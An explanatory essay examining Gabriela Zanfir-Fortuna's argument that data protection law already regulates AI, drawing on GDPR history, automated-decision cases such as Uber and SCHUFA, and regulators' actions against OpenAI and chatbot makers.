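# Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna's argument that data protection law already regulates AI

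## The claim and the law it rests on

Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna, a legal scholar of data protection, argues that data protection law already regulates much of artificial intelligence, and that people who call AI unregulated have overlooked it. Data protection law governs what companies and public bodies may do with information about identifiable people. The European Union's main data protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018. Many other countries have similar laws.

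Zanfir-Fortuna made the claim in *Why data protection legislation offers a powerful tool for regulating AI* (2025), an article for the London School of Economics' blog on European politics. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, faced their first existential legal challenges under data protection law. This surprised some people, she writes, because the field looks arcane next to AI ethics and the new AI statutes. In her view it was no accident, because data protection law arose in the 1960s and 1970s as a response to automation, computers and the idea of future "thinking machines".

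A year earlier she had made the same case to computer scientists in a talk titled "Unregulated? Think Again". Her abstract, on the Privacy Preserving AI workshop's *Scope and Topics* page, opens with Italy's month-long ban on ChatGPT in 2023. She complains that the public watches summits debate "vague future AI governance frameworks" while privacy commissioners, largely unnoticed, apply concrete rules to the same products.

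She does not claim in either text that data protection law is enough. In the article, she allows that AI law could be the next generation of data protection law, but warns that it may not achieve its aim if lawmakers do not build on the older rules. She is advising on how to write new law, and assumes that some will come.

Zanfir-Fortuna is Vice President for Global Policy at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit with headquarters in Washington. Her FPF staff page, *Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna*, also lists earlier work for the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions. Companies pay for much of the access and advice FPF offers, with fees from $15,000 to $100,000 or more, according to its *Member levels benefits*. FPF's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) also lists grants from the Gates Foundation, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and two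 US federal agencies. It lists staff of Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI as members of the council of FPF's AI centre, alongside academics and a member of the Italian data protection authority. FPF said in *About FPF* (2022) that it controls its own work and does not speak for any group of companies on policy. It is hard to say how this funding might influence her argument, because AI companies may dislike the claim that the law already binds them but might welcome an argument against adding a second layer of law.

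Zanfir-Fortuna does not number her premises. Put in order, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Legislators wrote data protection law in answer to computers and automation.
2. The law applies wherever someone processes personal data, whatever technology they use.
3. Its principles and rights therefore bind the people who build AI systems with personal data, and the people who deploy those systems.
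4. Independent authorities enforce it, and they have real powers.

If the law covers all processing of personal data, it covers AI that processes personal data, even if no legislator ever thought about AI. The history is therefore not strictly necessary to the argument, but it addresses the suspicion that regulators are stretching an old law to cover something it was never meant for.

The second premise also limits the claim. A model that forecasts the weather from satellite readings falls outside data protection law, however powerful it is. But the law covers more data than most people would guess. In *AI Meets the GDPR*, Pierre Dewitte (2025) describes the *Breyer* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a visitor's changing internet address as personal data in a website operator's hands, although the operator could identify the visitor only with the internet provider's help. Data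 counts as personal if anyone is reasonably likely to use the available means to identify the person. Better technology provides more ways to identify people, so a dataset that was anonymous when its owner released it may not stay anonymous.

### What the early laws covered

The German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection act in October 1970, and the act was expressly about computers. It covered the records that public authorities prepared for machine processing, the data they stored and the results of the processing. People could demand the correction of wrong data. A commissioner supervised all this and also watched whether computing shifted power between the branches of government.

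France followed in January 1978, after a public row over a government plan to link files on citizens through a single identification number, with a law that covered decisions as well as storage. Courts could not base a judgment of someone's behaviour on automated processing that profiled their personality, and administrations and companies could not base such a decision on that processing alone. People also gained the right to learn and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them. In 1995 the EU's Data Protection Directive extended a version of this rule to every member state, for decisions based solely on automated evaluation of things like creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work, and Article 22 of the GDPR descends from it.

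The historical premise largely holds, but it needs some qualification. The debate began in the 1960s, but the statutes came later, and the Hesse act bound only public bodies. Legislators were worried about centralized files and automated decisions, and nobody in 1978 was drafting rules for machines that write fluent text about people. The phrase "thinking machines" fits the French rule on automated judgments much better than the Hesse act. By 1995 the law also covered structured paper files, so it was no longer limited to computers.

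### A false crime, step by step

How the GDPR applies to a chatbot is easiest to see in a real dispute. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who Arve Hjalmar Holmen was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and had received a 21-year sentence. All of this was invented, and nobody has ever accused him of any crime. But the answer had his home town and the number of his sons right, and the age gap was close, according to noyb's *Complaint* (2025). noyb, a Viennese non-profit that brings data protection cases, filed it for him in March 2025 with Norway's data protection authority, the Datatilsynet. (Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR through the European Economic Area.)

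In *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*, The Decoder's reporters could not reproduce the answer with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. Without the full chat history, they could not rule out that earlier prompts had shaped it. noyb says that ChatGPT's memory function was off. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, OpenAI replied that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models.

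The GDPR applies only to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Opinions and assessments count, as Dewitte points out, and the information need not be private or sensitive. False information must count too, because otherwise the right to have wrong data corrected would have nothing to apply to. If noyb reports the answer accurately, the sentences on Holmen's screen are therefore personal data, and producing them is processing, the GDPR's term for practically anything one can do with such data.

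It is harder to say whether the model behind the sentences contains personal data, since it consists of numerical weights and has no file on Holmen. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, argue that most such models memorise some of their training data, and that even a little memorised personal data typically brings a model within data protection law. If the model itself counts as personal data, then Dewitte is right that merely giving it to another company is processing, and the duties apply to the product as well as to its individual answers.

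Those duties fall mainly on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. OpenAI is the obvious candidate for ChatGPT because it chose what the system is for and what to train it on. Controllers can also share the role. The Court of Justice held a clothing retailer jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting visitors' data through a "Like" button on the retailer's page. By the same logic, a company that builds someone else's chatbot into its own service could be a joint controller.

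The controller then needs at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task or legitimate interest. Boris Paal (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Challenge for Data Protection Law*, concludes that only consent and legitimate interest have great practical importance for AI. A company that trains a model on web pages has no practical way to ask everyone who appears in them for consent, which leaves legitimate interest. To rely on it, the controller must be pursuing a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the person's own interests and rights must not override it. noyb did not address this ground or ask the authority to decide whether OpenAI may train on such data at all.

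noyb relied on Article 5(1)(d), which requires personal data to be accurate and the controller to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data. It argues that OpenAI broke this rule because the output was false and OpenAI should have taken every reasonable step to prevent that. It also treats OpenAI's warning that output may be inaccurate as an admission that the model cannot comply.

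noyb's argument is weakest where the law requires only "reasonable" steps, because noyb does not identify one that OpenAI could have taken before the answer appeared but didn't. OpenAI might also borrow Paal's distinction between the data that go into a system and its output, which he regards as usually a mere prognosis. That distinction works for a credit score, which is openly a guess about the future, but works badly for a statement that someone was convicted of murder, which a reader will take as a report of something that happened.

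Holmen also has rights that he can use without going through a data protection authority. Article 15 lets him ask OpenAI whether it processes data about him, and get a copy of that data along with what OpenAI knows about its source. Article 16 entitles him to have inaccurate data corrected. Article 17 entitles him to have data erased on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing, subject to exceptions such as freedom of expression. A controller normally has one month to respond.

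Editing a person's entry in a customer database is routine, but a language model may have no entry to edit. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* reports that AI companies struggle to honour people's data protection rights because of how the models work. An operator can stop harmful output by blocking answers about a name, but the underlying association may remain in the model's weights. Holmen wrote to OpenAI and got what noyb calls a template answer.

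The next stage is a complaint to a data protection authority, which is free to file and which a non-profit can bring on the complainant's behalf. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model (train it further) until it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary limit on the processing of his data while the case runs, and suggested a fine. The authority can do all three. Fines for breaching the Article 5 principles can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

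None of that has happened yet. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases, and OpenAI has an Irish subsidiary. noyb tried to keep the Irish authority from taking the lead by naming only the American company in its complaint. It argued that the Dublin office, where it could find 22 employees on LinkedIn, most of them in sales and customer roles, took no real decisions about the model. The attempt seems to have failed, because noyb's case page records the Irish authority as lead by the end of June 2025. In late November 2026, twenty months after filing, noyb still listed the case as pending. Holmen's case is decent evidence that the GDPR has a rule for each stage of such a dispute, but it offers little support for the premise about enforcement, since the file has so far only moved from Oslo to Dublin.

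### Did the drafters have AI in mind?

Paal thinks they did not, or not sufficiently. He published his chapter in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and he finds AI "very difficult, if not impossible" to reconcile with the traditional principles of data protection. His reasons are specific:

- A controller must state its purposes when it collects data, but developers of self-learning systems often want to discover uses that nobody had planned.
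- It may collect only the data it needs, and nobody can say in advance how much data a model will need.
- It must delete data, or at least stop keeping them in identifiable form, once the purpose is met. This deprives developers of material they could train on again.
- It must explain the processing in plain language, even where its own engineers cannot trace how the system reached a result.
- If it relies on consent, people may withdraw that consent at any time, and Paal doubts that anyone can then practicably remove their data from a trained system.

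He proposes that legislators consider a separate legal basis for processing with AI. In the meantime, he favours lenient readings under which a controller would have to give people general information on how its system works, but not a substantiated explanation of a particular result.

The conflict Paal describes exists only because the GDPR binds AI developers, so he and Zanfir-Fortuna agree that the law applies. They disagree about whether it was intended to fit AI and whether it fits well.

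Dewitte gives a different account of the drafting, in which the GDPR is technology-neutral and its drafters deliberately left its provisions open-ended so that the values behind them would also apply to future technologies. They accepted some uncertainty so that the law would last. The ICO, the British regulator, takes a similar view in *Debunking data protection myths about AI* (2025), arguing that detailed prescriptions would leave gaps as the technology changes, though a regulator can be expected to speak well of the law it enforces. Zanfir-Fortuna has some first-hand knowledge of the drafting because she was on the European Data Protection Supervisor's team that advised the EU legislator on the GDPR, according to the World Bank's *Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna* profile.

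Dewitte's account answers the complaint that the drafters failed to mention AI. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about the principles themselves, and he calls reconciling them with AI "a delicate exercise". Words like "necessary" and "reasonable" can be read to cover new technology, but a duty to name one's purposes before collecting data is less flexible. A company that gathers text from across the web to build a general-purpose model will have trouble meeting that duty under almost any reading.

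Part of the disagreement also comes from the word "AI", which covers both software that judges people and models trained on other people's text. Legislators had software that judges people in mind from 1978 onwards and wrote rules for it three times. They did not foresee training on text at the scale of the web, so how the law's open-ended provisions apply to it depends on courts and authorities. Developers are most likely to need legitimate interest as their legal ground, but Paal found no specific points of reference in the GDPR for the balancing test it requires.

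## The first evidence: court and regulator cases on automated decisions

Zanfir-Fortuna's earliest evidence comes from cases on automated decision-making (ADM), in which software makes decisions about people with little or no human involvement. In May 2022 she and Sebastião Barros Vale, then a colleague at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), published *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, a study of how European courts and authorities had handled ADM. The study draws on more than 70 cases, comprising 19 court rulings and more than 50 enforcement decisions, opinions and guidance documents, from 18 countries of the European Economic Area, the UK and the European Data Protection Supervisor.

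The main finding from these cases is that the GDPR protected people even where Article 22, its special rule on automated decisions, did not apply. This matters for Zanfir-Fortuna's wider argument because Article 22 is narrow. If it were the only part of the GDPR that constrained such systems, most AI would go unregulated by the GDPR in practice.

Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna collected publicly available documents up to April 2022, so they could not count unlawful systems that nobody complained about or complaints that authorities closed without publishing anything. Their cases show that the law can stop a system, but not how often it does. The figure of 70 includes general guidance and cases in which an authority approved the system. Denmark's authority, for instance, let the football club Brøndby scan faces at its stadium to keep out about 50 banned spectators, on conditions such as not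 storing images that matched nobody on the list.

### How Article 22 works

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

A decision still counts as "solely" automated if an employee merely clicks "approve". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's data protection authorities agree on common positions, regards token human involvement as insufficient. In slides on their study *ADM Case Law under the GDPR*, Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna list what courts and authorities look for: whether the human has the authority and competence to change the outcome, who reports to whom, and whether staff have learned what to consider besides the algorithm's recommendation. The authority in the German state of Saxony applied the rule to hiring software that the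 state chancellery wanted to use. The software would have ranked applicants, and its ranking alone would have determined who got an interview.

Legal effects are fairly easy to identify, but "similarly significant" effects are harder. For these, authorities weigh factors such as how long the effect lasts, whether the person loses income, and whether the software used sensitive data or inferences about behaviour.

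Even a decision that meets both conditions may be lawful under one of three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person. Finland's authority read this strictly in 2019, when it objected to a credit company that automatically rejected applicants above a certain age. Age alone says nothing about solvency, it held, and the company would have had to consider the applicant's finances as well.
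- EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent. Italy's Supreme Court of Cassation has held that such consent is valid only if the person was adequately informed.

The exceptions are narrower for sensitive data, such as health data. A company that relies on contract or consent must also let the person get a human to intervene, express their view and contest the decision. Separate transparency provisions entitle the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

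### Unlawful without Article 22

The rest of the GDPR, including the need for a legal basis and the general principles, applies whether or not a human takes part in the decision. The study's overview, reprinted in ComplexDiscovery's *Serving Mankind?*, cites two cases about facial recognition in schools, neither of which depended on Article 22. A court in Marseille annulled a plan to scan pupils' faces at the gates of two schools, because the pupils had not freely consented and the schools could have checked badges instead. A Swedish school had to pay about €20,000 for taking attendance with facial recognition.

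The Budapest Bank case involved software closer to what most people would now call AI. The bank recorded its customer service calls, and each night the software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated the callers' emotional state. It then ranked customers by how likely they were to be angry or dissatisfied, and employees chose from the list whom to call back. The bank also used the results to rate its staff's work, according to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine*.

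The Hungarian authority did not assess the system under Article 22, because it had concluded early on that the software made no direct decisions. It still found many breaches, which the EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) summarises. The processing breached the rules on lawfulness (Articles 5(1)(a) and 6) and purpose limitation (Article 5(1)(b)). The bank had told callers nothing about the analysis (Articles 12 and 13), gave them no way to object to it (Article 21) and had not built data protection into the system (Articles 24 and 25). The bank's own impact assessment had rated the processing as high-risk but offered no real way to reduce the risk. In February 2022 the authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions and to continue the rest of the processing only if it complied with the GDPR. It also fined the bank 250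 million forints, about €650,000.

The case supports the study's main finding well, since the general rules stopped the emotion analysis even though employees made the final choice. But it was a fairly easy case, because the bank had not told callers about the analysis and knew that they could not object. If the bank had announced it and offered an opt-out, the authority might have had to decide the much harder question of whether a bank may guess at its customers' emotions at all.

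### Riders and drivers

In Italy, food delivery riders benefited from Article 22 and the general rules together. Deliveroo's software rated riders' performance, assigned orders and managed shift bookings. In July 2021 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined the company €2.5 million. Conformally's *Italian Data Protection Authority (Garante)* lists breaches of a dozen provisions. Deliveroo had not told riders enough about the algorithms (Articles 5(1)(a) and 13), had kept data for a flat six years (Article 5(1)(e)) and had skipped the impact assessment (Article 35). It had also breached the safeguards in Article 22(3) by not verifying that its decisions about riders were accurate. The Garante ordered Deliveroo to meet the transparency rules and check periodically that the systems' results were correct, as A&O Shearman's *Italian data protection authority fines 2 food delivery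 companies* reports.

Some of the protection in the study's workplace cases comes from labour law, either directly or through the GDPR's requirement that processing be lawful. An Italian statute forbids platforms to exclude workers or reduce their opportunities because they refuse jobs. The Garante found that Deliveroo's algorithm had excluded some riders for this reason, which breached the GDPR's principle of lawfulness, according to the study's chapter *ADM and the GDPR Case-Law in Specific Scenarios*. Seven months earlier, a labour court in Bologna had ruled against Deliveroo's ranking algorithm, "Frank", which took points from riders who missed booked work even if they had been ill or on strike. That court relied on labour and anti-discrimination law and reached no conclusion on Article 22.

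In Uber's dispute with its drivers, the extra protections for automated decisions depended on whether the decisions were "solely" automated. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, reports that in 2021 the Amsterdam District Court found that staff were meaningfully involved in Uber's fraud detection, so the protections did not apply, although Uber still had to disclose data behind its fraud allegations. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about the staff's involvement, calling the human reviews merely symbolic, and refused to let Uber withhold relevant explanations as trade secrets, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber did not explain the dismissals as ordered, and that October the District Court made it pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of noncompliance, according to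 the drivers' union ADCU in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced a far larger fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for breaching Article 22 and Article 13's duty to inform people (EDPB, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The investigation covered 2018 to 2022.

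This fine is about 330 times Deliveroo's, and it is the best evidence among these cases that an authority will enforce Article 22 against a large company. But the drivers waited six years for the decision, which Uber said it would appeal. The French authority received their collective complaint in 2020, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

### The same argument outside Europe

Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna extended the argument beyond Europe in "The Thin Red Line", a paper written with Katerina Demetzou, another FPF lawyer. The first part covers European enforcement, and the second compares the general data protection laws of Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Colombia, China and South Africa. All except Colombia's have a specific provision on automated decisions. All six cover automated processing of personal data even if a human is involved, and have strong transparency and fairness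 requirements. In 2023 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, gave the paper its Stefano Rodotà Award for the best article on data protection.

On receiving the award, Zanfir-Fortuna said that existing data protection duties are "more pressing than possible future AI legislation" because they already apply to existing AI systems, as Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Paper, "The Thin Red Line …"* reports. The paper's comparison of Europe with six other countries supports the claim that the law applies, and makes that claim harder to dismiss as peculiar to Europe. It is much weaker evidence of enforcement, because the European part draws on what authorities did, while the rest draws mainly on what statutes provide, and a broad statute may go unused.

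### Credit scores at the Court of Justice

When the 2022 study came out, courts and authorities disagreed on whether credit scoring falls under Article 22 of the GDPR. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled in 2014, before the GDPR, that credit scoring was not an automated decision if a human ultimately decided on the loan. The ruling favored credit bureaus, which produce scores and leave the decisions to lenders.

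The EU's Court of Justice decided *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had given a lender information about a woman known in the case as OQ, and the lender refused her credit. SCHUFA would not tell her how it had calculated her score, citing trade secrets. The Court held that a bureau makes an automated decision when it generates a score on which a lender "draws strongly", as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains. Otherwise the law would have had a gap, because the duty to explain the score would have fallen only on the lender, which did not know how the bureau had calculated it.

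The Court also settled that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so companies must obey it even if nobody invokes it. Authorities in the 2022 study had already read it that way. The Court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. This hardly mattered in OQ's case, because the referring German court had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with poor scores.

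In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court answered a question that Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna had listed as open in 2022: what counts as "meaningful information" about the logic of an automated decision, and whether a company can withhold it as a trade secret. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the Court required an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, from which the person can understand which of their data the company used and how. A complex formula is not enough, nor is a detailed account of every step if an ordinary person could not follow it. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest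 in the information.

National authorities and courts have begun to apply these rulings. In September 2025 Austria's authority prohibited the credit bureau KSV1870 from calculating and passing on a complainant's scores for automated decisions without consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated Credit Scoring Under Scrutiny in Europe*. German courts have been more reluctant. Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, accused them of following a "principle of ineffectiveness", a play on the EU principle that national courts must make EU rights effective. In October 2026, nearly three years after *SCHUFA*, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the bureau's blanket trade-secret defence and held that it must explain how it weighs each type of data. The judges criticised six appeal courts for demanding too much proof from consumers and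 sent four cases back to Dresden for rehearing, as Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*.

The EU Court's March 2026 ruling in *Brillen Rottler* concerned abusive requests for access to data and did not interpret Article 22. *Universal Versand* (C-568/25), referred to the Court in 2025, may clarify how significant a decision has to be for Article 22 to apply. In that case, an Austrian consumer association sued an online shop that uses credit ratings to refuse some customers payment options such as "buy now, pay later", according to MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025).

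### Software that only assists

Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, argues that the legal categories miss much of how governments use such software. Her examples come from migration and asylum, where automated systems often assist officials without replacing them. The GDPR's special protection depends on whether a decision is "solely" automated, and the protection in the EU's 2024 AI Act depends on whether a system counts as "high-risk". Suppose software estimates an asylum seeker's origin from their dialect and an official then decides the claim. A wrong estimate may do a lot of damage, but Article 22 of the GDPR probably does not apply if the official really considers the rest of the file.

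In 2022, the Hungarian authority stopped a bank's emotion analysis even though people made the decisions with the software's help. The Dutch authority also found that a government system for detecting benefit fraud breached the principle of fairness because it factored in whether applicants for childcare benefits had dual nationality.

But the general rules are weaker against a government than against a bank, because a public body can often rely on its public task or a legal obligation as its legal basis. The study's examples include an Austrian system for assessing jobseekers' chances of employment, which the public interest justified, and Dutch software for screening gun licence applications, which the law requires. The general rules also don't clearly provide the rights Article 22 adds, above all to contest a decision before a human and to learn the logic behind it. Most courts and authorities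 in the study thought companies and public bodies owed a fuller explanation of that logic only for decisions under Article 22, but Austria's authority required one for a marketing score.

*SCHUFA* narrows the gap by bringing some earlier steps in a decision under Article 22. Mike (2026) argues in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* that even an algorithm's intermediate output can now count as an automated decision. That could help the asylum seeker if officials nearly always follow the dialect estimate. If they treat it as one piece of evidence among several, Palmiotto's objection still largely holds.

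## Data protection authorities and generative AI since 2023

Zanfir-Fortuna extended her argument to chatbots in a 2023 article, "How Data Protection Authorities are De Facto Regulating Generative AI". While legislators were still drafting AI laws, authorities in Italy, Canada, Japan, Brazil, South Korea and elsewhere had begun investigating ChatGPT and similar services. The authorities had much the same concerns: whether companies had a legal basis for training on personal data, what they told people about it, whether people could get false data corrected or deleted, and how the services protected children.

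By her count, only two of these cases had led to official enforcement action at the time. Her list also includes the US Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating OpenAI under consumer law, so that investigation is evidence that older laws can apply to AI, but not that data protection law does.

In June 2023 the data protection authorities of the G7 countries said in a joint statement that existing laws apply to generative AI. The statement was not binding, but it shows that regulators already shared Zanfir-Fortuna's reading of the law. Practitioners have since used similar language. Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement* describes the GDPR as a "de facto enforcement framework for AI".

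### Italy against OpenAI

The Italian case began with a leak. On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. On 30 March the president of the Garante issued an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. At most 440 Italian users were caught up in the leak, and the order went well beyond it. According to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the authority suspected four breaches:

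- OpenAI had not properly informed users, or other people whose data it had collected, about what it did with the data.
- It had no legal basis for training its models on personal data.
- Some of what ChatGPT said about people was false, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate data.
- It did not check users' ages, although the service was meant for people over 13.

OpenAI suspended access to ChatGPT in Italy. On 11 April the Garante agreed to lift the ban if OpenAI took nine measures, seven of them by the end of the month. On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had complied with those seven, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. OpenAI had published an explanation of how it used personal data in training, and had given people in Europe a form for objecting or asking for deletion. Users could now keep their chats out of training. New users had to enter a date of birth, and existing users had to confirm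 their age. The Garante had told OpenAI to stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and to use either consent or legitimate interest instead. OpenAI chose legitimate interest. It said only that it was still researching how to correct false statements about people.

The other two measures were a plan for real age verification and an information campaign in the Italian media. In September 2023, OpenAI proposed using an outside company, Yoti, which can estimate a user's age from a selfie with an average error of 1.79 years. OpenAI was supposed to agree the campaign's content with the Garante first, but it placed notices in two newspapers without doing so, and its chief technology officer gave an interview to one of them. The Garante objected strongly, and the two sides never agreed on a campaign.

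In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58% of its worldwide turnover in 2023. It announced the decision on 20 December, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called it the first generative AI fine under the GDPR. Of the total, €5.68 million was for the failed campaign, €320,000 was for not reporting the leak to the Garante, and €9 million covered transparency, the legal basis for training and the missing age checks. The Garante also ordered a new campaign, this time for six months.

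OpenAI argued that it was a small research organisation that had never planned to run a major consumer service, and that it improved its practices once ChatGPT had grown enough to fall under the GDPR. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali replied that a company must comply before it starts processing personal data.

The Garante's finding on legal basis was only that OpenAI could not show it had identified one before it began training. The Garante did not base the fine on a finding that legitimate interest can never justify training on web data. Whether it can is the question other developers most need answered.

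In March 2025 a court in Rome suspended the Garante's fine against OpenAI, on condition that the company provided a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's decision for lack of jurisdiction. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act. But on 15 February 2024 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU establishment and became the lead authority under the one-stop-shop rule. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case must move to the new lead authority unless a final decision has already been made. The Garante made its decision about nine months after the Irish authority became the lead.

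The Garante had argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended by February 2024, and had sent only the continuing ones to the Irish data protection authority. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction, which would also have forced courts to examine the merits of a case just to find out which authority could hear it. Other European authorities with open files on OpenAI had handed them to Ireland.

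The judge upheld the first of OpenAI's ten grounds and did not examine the other nine, so no court has decided whether OpenAI broke the law. The judge also accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its penalty proceedings in January 2024, and annulled only the November decision. The orders of spring 2023, which had changed the product, were not at issue. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), published the day after the ruling, said that the ruling overturned the substance of the Garante's decision, but the full reasoning, released in May, does not support this. The same article described the findings against OpenAI as difficult to contest on the merits, but expressed doubt that the fine was proportionate.

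Still, the ruling means a company can change its regulator during a case by opening an office. OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary four days after the leak, as PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) points out, though the court made no finding about OpenAI's motives. The Irish authority now has both the Italian file on ChatGPT's accuracy and Holmen's complaint about murders that ChatGPT falsely attributed to him.

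### Canada, South Korea and the companion chatbots

Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta investigated ChatGPT together and published their findings on 6 May 2026. They looked at GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. OpenAI had retired both models by the time the investigation ended.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) records that the authorities accepted OpenAI's purpose in building ChatGPT but found its data collection overbroad. More than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from publicly accessible web pages, including social media and discussion forums, where people write about their health, their politics and each other. OpenAI argued that people had implicitly consented. The federal, Alberta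 and British Columbia authorities disagreed, because some of the data were sensitive and hardly anyone at the time would have expected a company to train a model on their posts. They also found that OpenAI had never assessed the general accuracy of its models' output about people.

The authorities agreed on most of the facts but reached different outcomes. The federal commissioner declared the matter "conditionally resolved" based on OpenAI's changes and promises. Quebec's authority left consent and retention unresolved. Alberta and British Columbia concluded that OpenAI has not obtained, and cannot obtain, the consent their laws require for scraped data. ChatGPT nevertheless remains available in both provinces, and their regulators joined in monitoring its improvements. This is the clearest case so far of data protection law applying to generative AI without settling the matter.

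Materials from Alberta's Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner quote the commissioner, Diane McLeod, as noting that ChatGPT arrived "nearly two decades after privacy law in Canada applied to the private sector". Zanfir-Fortuna likewise argues that data protection law already regulates AI.

South Korea's authority acted much faster and on a much smaller scale, fining OpenAI 3.6 million won (about $2,800 at the time) in July 2023 over the March leak, which affected 687 users in the country.

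Italy has since fined the makers of companion chatbots, which play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. It fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million in April 2025, according to Slaughter and May's *To enforce or not*, which adds that only some authorities are stepping up enforcement. In July 2026 the Garante fined Character Technologies, the American operator of Character.AI, €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* lists the company's failings as poor information for users, a late impact assessment, weak protection of minors and the late appointment of an EU representative. Only companies without an establishment in the EU need such a representative, which probably explains why Italy could act alone this time.

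### What the EDPB told authorities to ask

In 2024 the national authorities had no common position on some basic questions about AI models. The Irish authority put these questions to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) in September, and the Board replied in December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion covers models trained on personal data but leaves aside some hard issues, such as the special rules for sensitive data.

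**When is a model anonymous?** The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer whose model counts as anonymous avoids most further duties for the model itself. A model built to provide information about people in its training data, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to imitate it, can never qualify. For any other model, it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model. It must also be very unlikely that anyone would obtain such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident. The Board requires both likelihoods to be "insignificant" for every person in the training data.

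As with other data, the answer depends on the means people are reasonably likely to use, so a model that anyone can download needs to withstand more than a model that only a company's employees can reach. The developer has to prove its case with documents, such as records of how it filtered the data and how well the model resisted known extraction attacks. If it cannot, the authority may find that it has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

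The test is strict and will be difficult for a large language model trained on the open web to pass. The Board did not adopt the simpler view that a model is only a set of numbers and so never contains personal data.

The Board supplied some of the guidance on whether a developer can rely on legitimate interest that Paal had found lacking in the GDPR, and it set out the test in three steps.

1. The interest must be lawful, precisely stated and real. Developing a conversational agent to assist users can qualify.
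2. The processing is not necessary if the developer could achieve its purpose just as effectively with less personal data, or with none.
3. In the balancing itself, authorities should look at how sensitive the data are, how much the developer collected and what might happen to people as a result. They should also ask what people could reasonably expect. A line in a privacy policy does not prove that anyone expected their posts to end up in a training set.

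A developer that would fail the third step can try to tip the balance with extra safeguards, which must go beyond what the GDPR already requires. It might replace names in the training data with fake ones, skip websites whose operators object to scraping, or delay using the data it collects so that people have time to object. It might also offer an unconditional opt-out, which goes further than the ordinary right to object.

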